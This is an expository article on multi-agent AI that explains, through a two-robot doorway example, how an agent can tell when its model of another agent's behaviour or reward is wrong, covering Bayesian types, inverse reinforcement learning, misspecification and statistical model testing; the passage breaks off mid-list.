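# Detecting when a model of another agent is wrong, and deciding when to update it

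## The observer, the observed agent and the model

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Warehouse robots, poker programs and driverless cars are all agents. Agents that share a space affect one another's results, so many keep a model of the others to anticipate what they will do, which can help them plan better. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines such a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general style of play. The agent that keeps the model is the observer, and the agent it models is the observed agent. Researchers call this opponent modelling because much of the early work concerned chess and similar games, and many still write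 "opponent" when the other agent is a teammate.

A model of this kind can be wrong from the start or become wrong when the observed agent changes its behaviour. The observer usually cannot inspect the other agent's program, so it has to judge whether the model is accurate, and whether to revise it, from a record of what the agent did, in what circumstances and with what result.

### States, actions, rewards and best responses

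The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the situation at one moment. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting, higher for better results. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

When several agents act in one environment, the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do. The observer's best response, the policy that gets it the most reward, therefore depends on the other agents' policies. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sets this out formally. If another agent changes its policy, a best response the observer learned earlier may get less reward, even though nothing else in the environment has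 changed.

Two robots at a doorway give a small example. They meet there repeatedly, and only one can pass at a time. The observer can go first or wait. Going first pays +1 if the other robot yields and −2 if it does not; waiting pays 0. If the other robot yields with probability *p*, going first pays on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = 3*p* − 2,

which is above zero when *p* is greater than 2/3. The observer's model puts *p* at 0.8. Going first should then earn 0.4 per meeting, and it is the best response. Later the true probability falls to 0.5. Going first now loses 0.5 per meeting on average, and the observer ought to wait, but as long as it relies on the old figure it will keep going first.

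### What the observer can see

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort environments into four levels of observability. At the lowest level, an agent sees only its own rewards. At the second, which most learning algorithms assume, it also sees the other agents' actions. At the third, it also sees the payoffs the other agents receive, and at the highest, it knows the complete reward function before play begins.

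At the doorway, an observer that registers only its own reward can work out whether the other robot yielded after going first, because it has received either +1 or −2. When it waits, it receives 0 whatever the other robot does, so it learns nothing. An observer that can watch the other robot's movements learns something at every meeting, provided its sensors are working. Some formal models therefore distinguish between interacting with another agent and receiving a signal about it. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which two agents can interact without the observer receiving any signal about the other, in which case the observer's beliefs don't change.

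The observer usually can't see the other agent's rewards. The +1 and −2 are the observer's own payoffs, and it can't tell from them whether the other robot earns reward for fast deliveries or loses it for collisions. The problem remains even when the agents cooperate. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, which covers agents that must cooperate with strangers, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) point out that teammates with a common objective may also have individual ones, like a footballer whose contract pays a bonus for goals.

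The observed agent may also act on information that the observer lacks. Economists have long built this into their models of choice (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In these models, a person picks the best option given everything that person knows, and the choices look random to an outsider who sees only part of that information. For example, the other robot might yield whenever its battery is above a certain level. An observer that cannot read the battery sees only that the robot yields about eight times in ten.

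### Three kinds of model

The most direct approach is to learn to predict an agent's actions from its past actions. George Brown published the classic version, "fictitious play", in 1951. It uses the frequency of each past action as its future probability. If the other robot has yielded at 80 of 100 meetings, the predicted probability that it will yield at the next one is 0.8. Newer versions fit an adjustable function to the same kind of record. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), each agent fits its predictor to its own past encounters with another agent by minimising the squared error, without access to that agent's policy parameters or internal state.

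The hard part of designing such a predictor is choosing what the prediction should depend on. A single frequency misses any pattern in when the robot yields, but keeping a separate frequency for every recent history soon becomes unmanageable. Albrecht and Stone note that a model which conditions on the last *n* observations, each with *m* possible values, may need *m* to the power *n* separate distributions. Ten past meetings with two outcomes each would require 1,024 distributions, most of them based on few observations or none.

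A belief over a fixed set of types needs far less data. Each type is a complete behaviour model, which gives the probability of every action in every situation. The types may come from an expert or from earlier interactions. Mirsky and colleagues describe one project that took its types from programs a large class of students had written for an assignment. The observer starts with a probability for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action, multiplying it by the probability that the type gave to the action and then rescaling so that the probabilities of all types add up to 1.

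Suppose the observer considers two types, a courteous robot that yields with probability 0.9 and a hurried one that yields with probability 0.3. If it gives the courteous type a probability of 5/6, its overall prediction that the robot will yield is 0.8. One refusal lowers the probability of the courteous type to 5/12 and the prediction to 0.55, which is low enough to make waiting the better choice. The same refusal would change the frequency count only from 80 in 100 to 80 in 101, or about 0.79. The advantage of using types is this faster updating, which depends on the set containing the true type or one close to it.

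Shukla and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their agents hold beliefs over a few behaviour prototypes, which they update after every signal, and they adjust the prototypes themselves more slowly, from batches of signals. Each agent then chooses actions at random, favouring those with high expected reward given its current prediction. In tests on twelve small synthetic games, the method lost less reward after opponents switched behaviour than the other online methods tested. Shukla and colleagues also prove that the model with the better predictive record can adapt worse after a switch when two behaviours look alike under the observer's current actions but require different responses later.

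The remaining kind of model describes what the observed agent wants. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the agent's reward function from its behaviour. The agent need not cooperate. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the method to attackers on computer networks. The observer takes sequences of states and actions, treats the unknown reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation, and looks for the weights that best explain the attacker's actions.

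A reward function alone predicts nothing. It needs a rule that links reward to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioural model. (It is only one part of a behaviour model in the sense used above, which gives the action probabilities themselves.) The strictest rule holds that the agent always takes a best action. A common looser one, Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of action *a* in state *s* as

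P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions *a*′ and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The rationality coefficient β fixes how strongly the agent favours high-reward actions. At zero it acts at random; as β grows, it comes close to always choosing the best action.

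In the doorway example, what the observer infers about the other robot's preference depends on the decision rule it assumes. Let Δ be the amount by which the other robot values yielding above not yielding. Its probability of yielding is then 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which equals 0.8 when βΔ is about 1.39. A robot with a strong preference that it follows loosely (Δ = 1.39, β = 1) yields with this probability, and so does a robot with a weak preference that it follows strictly (Δ = 0.28, β = 5). Observing more meetings at this doorway cannot distinguish the two. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the IRL problem inherently ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adds that the rule itself is also ambiguous. Unless the observer assumes a correct link from reward to behaviour, many pairs of reward and rule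 explain the same actions, and choosing the simplest pair does not generally identify the true one.

Opponent modelling and IRL therefore overlap but usually have different aims. Most opponent modelling tries to predict what the other agent will do next. IRL tries to infer the agent's reward, in the hope that it will still be informative when circumstances change. If the building's owner widened the doorway, past frequencies would be a poor guide, but an observer that knew what the other robot wanted could work out how it would now behave. Rawat and Rust describe a large practical case in which Google Maps engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent on their measure of quality. However, Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard rules, the ambiguity in an inferred reward is harmless while the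 observer uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but that the reward is not guaranteed to transfer soundly to a new environment.

### Four reasons why a prediction fails

Suppose the other robot refuses to yield at three meetings in a row, although the model assigned each refusal a probability of only 0.2. The observer needs some idea of the cause before it reacts, because a fix for one cause can make matters worse if the cause is different.

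*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates randomness that no further data can remove from errors that come from too little data, from a model class that excludes the truth, and from a shift between the conditions of learning and the conditions of use. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (Sloman, Caprio and Kaski, 2025) gives almost the same list. The division also applies to a model of another agent's behaviour, because such a model is a probabilistic predictor, though neither work is about agents that model each other.

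Refusals can occur by chance even when the observer's model is correct. With *p* = 0.8, the observer should expect one refusal in five, and the probability of refusals at all three of any given set of three meetings is 0.8 per cent. Two robots that meet every day will eventually see three refusals in a row. The observer should then leave the model alone, because rewriting a correct model after an unlucky run replaces it with a worse one.

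**A badly estimated parameter.** The estimate of 0.8 may come from ten meetings, in eight of which the other robot yielded. A robot that yields with probability 0.6 would yield in at least eight of ten meetings about 17 per cent of the time, and going first against that robot loses 0.2 per meeting on average. In this case the form of the model is right but one number in it is wrong. The observer should collect more observations and pool them with the old ones, which are still good evidence.

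If the observed agent changes so that the true probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the old observations mislead the observer. An observer that has seen 80 yields in 100 meetings and keeps pooling all its data will need, on average, another 80 meetings before its estimate falls to 2/3, and will lose about 40 points in that time by going first. With 1,000 earlier meetings, the delay would be 800 meetings and the loss about 400 points. More data from before the change slows the observer's recovery, so it has to discard the old record or give it less weight, and how much less depends on the kind of change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish agents that adapt by small, bounded steps, usually called drift, from agents that may jump to a different strategy at any moment, usually called a switch.

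**Misspecification.** The truth may lie outside the hypothesis space, the set of models that the observer can consider. For example, if the robot in fact yields with probability 0.5, neither of the observer's two types, courteous at 0.9 and hurried at 0.3, is right. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that a learner's belief concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between probability distributions. Here that candidate is the hurried type. The observer becomes almost certain of a model that is off by 0.2, and its beliefs will not reveal the error, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. The observer still chooses correctly in this case, because waiting is best at both 0.3 and 0.5, but in other cases the same kind of error could lead it to choose wrongly. According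 to *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), a learner with a misspecified model can hold wrong beliefs even if it never stops experimenting with different actions.

A misspecified model can also make predictable behaviour look random. For example, the other robot might always yield when it is empty, never yield when it carries a load, and carry a load half the time. An observer that models this behaviour with a single probability of yielding will settle on 0.5, wait at every meeting and earn nothing. Its long-run average is exactly right, but each refusal looks like chance. An observer that took the load into account would go first when the other robot was empty and wait otherwise, earning an average of 0.5 per meeting. Haußmann and colleagues make the general point that a richer model can often capture structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise. More observations would only make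 the first observer more confident in 0.5, and discarding old ones would not help. It has to widen its hypothesis space, in this case by letting the prediction depend on the load.

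## What counts as a mismatch

A model of another agent is rarely exact. An observer that revised its model after every discrepancy would have little time for anything else, so it has to know which errors matter. A model can have any one of three kinds of mismatch without the others. In a predictive mismatch, the model gives the wrong probabilities for the other agent's actions. In a reward mismatch, it attributes the wrong goal to the agent. In a decision-relevant mismatch, it leads the observer to choose a worse action than an accurate model would.

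### Wrong probabilities and wrong decisions

Let π(*a* | *s*) be the true probability that the observed agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let *m*(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the observer's model gives. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences over all actions:

TV(π, *m*) = ½ Σ |π(*a* | *s*) − *m*(*a* | *s*)|.

It lies between 0, when the two distributions are identical, and 1, when they have no action in common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighting each action by how often the agent really takes it:

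KL(π ‖ *m*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) ln [π(*a* | *s*) / *m*(*a* | *s*)].

Total variation limits how far off the observer's expected reward can be. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how fast evidence against the model builds up, because it is the average amount by which one observation raises the log-odds of the true distribution over the model's. It is infinite if the agent sometimes takes an action that the model rules out.

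In the doorway example, the model puts the probability of yielding at 0.8. If the true probability falls to 0.7, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.028. The observer would need a little over 100 meetings, on average, before the record favoured 0.7 over 0.8 by 20 to 1. This is a predictive mismatch, but it changes no decision, because going first still earns an average of 3 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.1 per meeting and waiting earns nothing. A fall to 0.5 would make waiting the better choice.

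To put a number on this difference, let *U*(*x*, π) be the observer's average reward from action *x* when the other agent behaves according to π, and let *x*ₘ be the action that looks best under the model. (In a longer task, *x* stands for a whole policy.) The cost of relying on the model is then

loss = maxₓ *U*(*x*, π) − *U*(*x*ₘ, π),

and a mismatch is decision-relevant when this loss is above zero. The table compares the measures for four true probabilities, with the model fixed at 0.8.

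| True probability of yielding | Total variation | KL divergence | Best action | Loss per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.223 | Go first | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.028 | Go first | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.061 | Wait | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.223 | Wait | 0.50 |

A robot that always yields and a robot that yields half the time have the same divergence from the model. The observer loses nothing by being wrong about the robot that always yields, but it loses half a point per meeting by being wrong about the other. Total variation also fails to separate harmless errors from harmful ones, since a distance of 0.20 is harmless here and a distance of 0.15 is not.

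Total variation still gives the observer a safety margin. Under the model, going first has an expected advantage of 0.4 over waiting. In a single meeting the advantage is either +1 or −2, a difference of 3, so an error of size TV can shift the expected advantage by at most 3 × TV. An error smaller than 0.4/3, or about 0.13, therefore cannot change the best action. An observer whose estimate was 0.68 would have almost no margin, because a fall to 0.66 would make waiting better, though only by an average of 0.02 per meeting.

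Shukla and colleagues measured the size of a shift separately from its effect on the best response. In the same twelve games, where each player has three actions, they changed the opponent's action probabilities once, at round 100, by a total variation distance of 0.10, 0.30 or 0.70. They tested each size in 36 conditions. The small shift changed the best response in 5 conditions (about one in seven), the medium shift in 10 and the large shift in 26, so more than a quarter of the large shifts left the best response unchanged. These proportions depend on the payoffs of the games, which the researchers constructed, and would differ in another set of games.

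Their main experiment shows a similar gap between predicting well and acting well. Of the four online methods they compared, a Bayesian filter that allows for switches predicted opponents best in the rounds after a switch. It also lost the most reward in those rounds, 207.8 points against 163.0 for their own method. (Each method chose its own actions and so saw somewhat different data, which means that the comparison is between complete methods and does not isolate the effect of prediction.)

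An observer that reacts only to the size of its prediction errors will therefore react to harmless changes and overlook some harmful ones. It still has reason to record the harmless changes, because they can bring a decision closer to reversing. After a fall from 0.8 to 0.7, going first is still right, but its expected advantage has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1, and a further fall of 0.04 would reverse the decision.

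Averages can also hide a predictive mismatch. Both measures apply to one situation at a time, so an overall score has to weight the situations, usually by how often they occur. A model can therefore score well overall while being badly wrong about a situation that rarely arises or that the observer's own behaviour prevents.

### Why a confident belief is not evidence

An observer that keeps a belief over several types cannot judge how accurate its model is from how certain that belief is. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy make this point in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), calling such beliefs "no measure of truth". Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the types to sum to one, so the last action changes the belief only according to how well each type predicted it relative to the others. If every type predicted the action badly, the belief does not show it.

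Suppose the observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be a courteous type, which yields with probability 0.9, or a very hurried type, which yields with probability 0.2. The robot actually yields with probability 0.6, so the observer ought to wait. After 100 meetings, the robot has yielded 60 times. Each yield multiplied the odds in favour of the courteous type by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each refusal divided them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds are now 4.5⁶⁰/8⁴⁰, or about 1,170 to 1. The observer therefore gives the courteous type a probability of 99.9 per cent and goes first, expecting to gain 0.7 per meeting but losing 0.2 on average.

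The same record is overwhelming evidence against the courteous type when the observer considers that type alone. A courteous robot would yield about 90 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 3, so 60 yields are ten standard deviations too few. A hurried robot would yield about 20 times, with a standard deviation of 4, so 60 yields are ten standard deviations too many. Both types fit the record very badly, but the observer's belief shows only that one fits slightly better than the other. To find out that a type fits badly, the observer has to test it directly against the data. Albrecht and colleagues also developed a method for this.

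An observer's beliefs about an agent's type can be wrong even when the true type is among the candidates. If the agent's type never changes and the observer gives every candidate some initial probability, the observer's predictions eventually become accurate. Albrecht and colleagues extend this result from earlier work in game theory. However, the observer may never learn which type it faces. In one of their examples, two types cooperate for as long as the observer does. When the observer defects, one type starts defecting permanently with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once the agent starts defecting, both types behave identically, so no later observation can distinguish them.

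If the agent changes type from one meeting to the next, the usual update can fail. Suppose the two candidates are a robot that always yields and a robot that never does, and the real robot tosses a coin each time to decide which to imitate. After one yield and one refusal, both candidates have probability zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined. An observer can avoid this by adding the probabilities that a type gave to the past actions instead of multiplying them. But when the agent has a single fixed type, the sum may never identify it with certainty. In another example from the same work, the sum converges to a probability of 2/3 for the true type, while the product converges to 1.

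### When wrong types still support optimal play

Wrong types do not always hurt the observer. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent that alternates between left and right, starting with left. The observer has to match the agent's action once. It considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type is correct only about half the time, but both correctly predict that the agent will go right on its second move, so the observer finishes by that move.

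If the observer's only candidate is a type that alternates in the opposite order, starting with right, the observer expects every move to succeed but always picks the wrong action, so it never finishes. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types critical if it can trap the observer in this way. The observer then stays forever in a part of the task where it always sees a way to finish and some action really would lead to the finish.

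To find out how wrong the types can safely be, they compare the observer with an ideal one that always knows the other agent's true type. Both receive a payoff of 1 for completing the task and nothing otherwise. Provided the set of types is not critical, the observer can match the ideal one to a degree that depends on how its choices compare:

- If each action it chooses has a real chance of leading to completion, it has some chance of finishing whenever the ideal observer has.
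- If it only enters states that the ideal observer might also enter, it is certain to finish whenever the ideal observer is.
- If it only chooses actions that the ideal observer might also choose, it finishes with the same probability, as long as neither of them prefers to finish early.

None of these conditions guarantees that the observer finishes as quickly as the ideal one. Albrecht and colleagues guarantee this with a stronger condition, probabilistic bisimulation. It requires that the states of the task can be sorted into groups such that, from any two states in the same group, the real and the ideal process move into each group with equal probability. Finished states may share a group only with other finished states. If such a grouping exists, the observer is as likely as the ideal one to finish within any given number of steps. The types can still predict the wrong actions, as long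 as the errors don't change the probabilities of moving between groups.

Standard model-checking algorithms can verify this condition, but they need the other agent's true types as input. A designer can run the check in advance against agents whose programs are available. An observer in the middle of an encounter with an unfamiliar agent lacks that input, but it can include among its candidates a predictor that learns from the agent's actions, as Albrecht and colleagues suggest. If the predictor is guaranteed to learn the correct behaviour, the set of candidates will eventually stop being critical.

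The doorway does not fit their assumption about payoffs, because each meeting has its own payoff. Wrong models can still support optimal play there, because any model that puts the probability of yielding above 2/3 leads to the best action against any robot whose true probability is above 2/3.

### Right predictions and the wrong reward

An observer needs the right reward function to predict how the other robot would behave in a different building, or to help it. This raises the question of what makes a reward function right.

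The numerical distance between two reward functions doesn't measure how much the preferences they describe differ. Multiplying a reward function by a hundred changes its numbers greatly but leaves the preferences the same, while two functions that assign 0.01 and −0.01 to yielding are numerically close but describe opposite preferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) therefore compare reward functions by whether they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, whether they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that the rankings match exactly when a combination of three changes turns one function into the other.

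**Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

**Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(*s*) to each state and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. The discount rate, γ, is the factor a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. After discounting, the amount added when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves.

**Redistribution** changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. If a push opens a door half the time, a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same effect as a reward of 1 in either case.

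These changes explain why many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a given β behaves identically under two reward functions if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. The same holds for the maximum-causal-entropy rule, another common assumption in IRL. An agent following this rule maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its choices random. An observer that correctly assumes either rule can therefore recover how the agent ranks all policies in that environment, but not the reward function itself.

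Optimal behaviour reveals less about an agent's preferences than suboptimal behaviour does. A robot that always takes the shortest corridor never shows whether it would rather make a long detour or hit a wall. Two reward functions that rank these outcomes differently can have the same optimal policy, so an observer that predicts the robot perfectly may still have inferred the wrong one.

### When the assumed decision rule is wrong

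So far the observer has known the rule that links the agent's reward to its behaviour, but usually it has to guess that rule. In Skalse and Abate's description of the problem, the observer assumes that a rule *f* turns reward functions into policies, while the agent follows a different rule *g*. With unlimited data, the observer sees the policy *g*(*R*) that the true reward function *R* produces, and settles on some reward function *R̂* for which *f*(*R̂*) = *g*(*R*). Its predictions are then perfect in the environment where it observed the agent, even though its rule is wrong and its reward function may be wrong too.

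They call *f* robust to misspecification with *g* if an observer who assumes *f* when the true rule is *g* always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. They also require that *f* can produce every policy that *g* can, so the observer never sees behaviour it considers impossible, and that the observer would infer an equivalent reward function if *f* were the true rule. The table shows which misspecification each standard rule is robust to.

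| Rule the observer assumes | The inferred reward has the right optimal policies if the agent really… | The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly if the agent really… |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | follows exactly this rule, taking every optimal action | no guarantee, even if the rule is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
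| Maximum causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | maximises causal entropy, with any weight α |

These conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The assumption of optimal behaviour tolerates no error. The Boltzmann assumption tolerates much more if the observer only needs the right optimal policies. For instance, the other robot might choose carefully near the doorway and carelessly elsewhere, so no single β describes it. The observer would still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies, but it could misjudge how the robot ranks the other policies.

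An error in β alone does no harm to the ranking. The observer at the doorway cannot tell a strong preference for yielding from a weak one, but in either case it infers correctly that the robot prefers to yield. The observer would have to know β only if it needed the strength of the preference, for example to weigh it against something outside the task. (Some methods estimate β online for a different purpose, to notice behaviour that no candidate goal explains.)

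None of the three rules is robust to an error in the discount rate or in the observer's model of how actions change the state. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a small error in either to do only limited damage, but they could not check this because their method classified two reward functions only as equivalent or not. A year later, they measured the distance between reward functions instead and found that their expectation was wrong.

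### How a small error in behaviour becomes a large error in reward

The distance that Skalse and Abate (2024) use in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* belongs to a family called STARC metrics. To compute it, one takes all the reward functions that differ from *R* by potential shaping and redistribution, picks the smallest of them, and scales it to length 1. If *s*(*R*) is the result, the distance is

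*d*(*R*, *R̂*) = ½ ‖*s*(*R*) − *s*(*R̂*)‖,

where the bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions lie close to 0.5. The distance also limits the damage from using the wrong reward function. If an agent switches to a policy that *R̂* ranks at least as high as its old one, the most it can lose under *R* is proportional to *d*(*R*, *R̂*). A reward mismatch of size ε can then be defined as a distance of ε.

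With this distance, the condition for robustness takes a compact form. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy is certain to infer the reward function to within ε if and only if

*g*(*R*) = *f*(*t*(*R*)) for every *R*,

where *t* is some transformation that moves each reward function by a distance of at most ε. In other words, the agent must behave exactly as the assumed rule would make it behave if its reward function were slightly different. For an observer that assumes optimal behaviour, no wrong rule meets the requirements once ε is small enough. The only exception is a task with a single state and two actions, such as the doorway.

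The condition concerns small changes in reward. It would be more useful to know that a small error in the predicted behaviour leads to a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds only if reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They then show that no continuous rule has this property, where a continuous rule is one in which small numerical changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy rules are both continuous.

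The doorway shows why. Suppose one robot receives 10.01 for yielding and 10 for refusing, and another receives 10 for yielding and 10.01 for refusing. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the first yields with probability 0.5025 and the second with probability 0.4975. The total variation distance between their policies is only 0.005, so telling them apart would take a very long record. Yet their preferences are opposite, and the distance between their reward functions is 1, the largest possible. Ruling out small reward functions does not remove the problem, because these are not small, although nearly all of their size comes from the 10 points each robot receives whatever it does. Even an observer with the right decision rule can make this error, because its estimate of the policy from a limited number of meetings will be off by at least this much.

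An error in the discount rate works differently. Suppose the other robot can reach its charging point directly or through the doorway, and discounts each step by a factor of 0.9. Add 90 points to its reward for reaching the doorway and subtract 100 from its reward for the next step. The robot will behave as before, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so an observer cannot tell from its behaviour which reward function it has. At a discount rate of 0.95, however, the change makes the route through the doorway worse by 5 points. Larger numbers can make this difference arbitrarily large, however close the two discount rates are. Skalse and Abate prove that any such error can produce a distance of at least 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next. This matters in practice because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

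A wrong model of the environment has the same effect. Suppose a robot that tries to move right on a slippery floor is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal move, so the robot behaves identically under both reward functions. On a dry floor, where it always goes straight, the first reward function makes it move right and the second makes it avoid moving right.

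A bound on prediction error therefore does not by itself bound reward error. An observer that has verified its predictions of the other robot's behavior in this corridor to within one percentage point may still infer the reverse of the robot's actual preferences.

The result covers the worst case, so the guarantee fails if the observer could confuse even one pair of reward functions, however implausible they are. The theorem about small behavioural errors also assumes that the observer considers every reward function of some fixed size. Prior knowledge can protect against such errors. If the doorway observer knew that β was 1 and that the other robot's preference was worth at least 0.5 points one way or the other, the robot would have to yield either more than 62 per cent of the time or less than 38 per cent, so a small error could not reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate also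 point out that an error in the discount rate does not matter if only one transition in the whole task carries a reward, because the rate then does not affect which policy is best.

There is also some evidence that typical errors are milder than the worst case. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a wrong decision rule can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors can shrink as the rule becomes more accurate. They also cite Cao and colleagues (2021), who showed that an observer can narrow down the reward function by combining observations from several environments. Besides accurate predictions in one environment, the observer therefore needs either a defensible restriction on what the agent could want or evidence from another environment.

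### Good results from a wrong model

An observer can't reliably avoid these difficulties by judging its model by the rewards the observer earns. A study of language models playing hide-and-seek shows that even consistently high rewards can be weak evidence that the model is good enough.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play 50-round matches against computer programs. In each round, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they do not, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers knew the exact probability of each opponent's next action and could compare the models' forecasts with it.

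The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on records of earlier games labelled with the action to take. Against a program that models how its opponent learns, the model went from losing an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker to gaining 2.3. As hider, its average loss fell from 14.4 points to 1.2. The researchers tested forecasts on a second version, trained to describe the opponent's strategy and next action before choosing its own. Its payoffs also rose in both roles. Fine-tuning reduced the mean squared error of its forecasts from 0.168 to 0.131, but a constant guess of 0.5 had an error of only 0.052.

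The forecast test was small, with six matches of ten rounds, and it used the model's confidence in each possible answer as its forecast instead of asking for a number. But Xie and colleagues' explanation does not depend on these details. With two actions and these payoffs, all forecasts on the same side of 0.5 lead to the same choice. If the opponent will choose an action with probability 0.55 and the model forecasts 0.95, its forecast is far worse than a guess of 0.5, but it still makes the right choice.

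A player who tosses a coin averages zero in this game, whatever the opponent does. Fine-tuning therefore took the model from losing heavily to about the level of a coin toss, which it could have reached just by becoming harder to predict. The improvement didn't fully carry over to a new opponent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the version that gave only its action earned 1.9 points per match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider.

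An accurate model of the opponent can still improve a player's choices, even though a good payoff does not prove that the player has one. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's actual beliefs about what it would do next, in place of its own estimate of them, it made the best available choice in 96.3 per cent of 54 decisions, up from 66.7 per cent.

At the doorway, an observer's rewards can match its expectations exactly even when its model is badly wrong. Suppose the model puts the other robot's probability of yielding at 0.3, so the observer waits at every meeting and receives 0, as expected. If the other robot begins to yield every time, the observer still receives 0. It misses out on a point at each meeting, with no sign of the change in its rewards.

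## Testing a fixed model against observed actions

An observer can test whether its model of another agent could plausibly have produced the actions it has seen, even without a rival model. The observer computes a number from those actions, works out how that number would vary if the model were right, and checks whether the observed value is unusual. The p-value is the probability, if the model is right, of a value at least as extreme as the observed one. Statisticians call this kind of checking model criticism.

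Under the model, the other robot has a probability of 0.8 of yielding at every meeting at the doorway. Suppose it yields at only 10 of 20 meetings. If the model were correct, the robot would yield 10 times or fewer in only 0.26 per cent of such records, so an observer using a 1 per cent significance level would reject the model. Most models are harder to check than this one because their predictions change with the situation.

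### Why likelihoods and frequencies mislead

An obvious number to compute is the average log-probability that the model gave to the actions. A high value does not show that the model is right. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) uses a neural network trained on human choices to score the actions of language-model agents, and includes a formula for what such a score measures. Per step, the expected score is

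−H(π) − KL(π ‖ *m*),

where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's behaviour, a measure of how random it is, and the second term is the divergence between the agent and the model. An agent can therefore score well by being predictable as well as by matching the model. A robot that really yields with probability 0.8 has an average score of −0.50 under the doorway model. A robot that always yields scores −0.22, which is better, although the model is wrong about it. The observer has to compare the score with what the model's own actions would earn, not with the highest possible score.

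Action frequencies are another natural choice. Albrecht and Stone describe several earlier agents that compared a model's predicted probabilities with the average frequencies over a window of past actions. This works when the model predicts the same probabilities at every step, as in the example of 20 meetings, but it can fail completely when the predictions change. Suppose the observer's model predicts that the other robot yields with probability 0.95 when empty and 0.05 when loaded. The real robot does the reverse, and it carries a load half the time. The predicted and actual frequencies of yielding are then both one half, even though the model is wrong about nearly every meeting.

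### How Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test works

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test for models whose predictions may depend on the whole history of the interaction. It starts from a score function, which turns a sequence of actions and the model's predictions for those steps into one number. Let *m*(*a* | *h*) be the probability the model gives to action *a* after history *h*, and let *a*τ be the action taken at step τ after history *h*τ. They use three scores:

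- *z*₁ is the average over all steps of *m*(*a*τ | *h*τ) / maxₐ *m*(*a* | *h*τ). It compares the probability of the action taken with that of the likeliest action.
- *z*₂ is the average over all steps of 1 − Σₐ *m*(*a* | *h*τ) |*m*(*a*τ | *h*τ) − *m*(*a* | *h*τ)|. It compares the probability of the action taken with that of a typical action drawn from the model.
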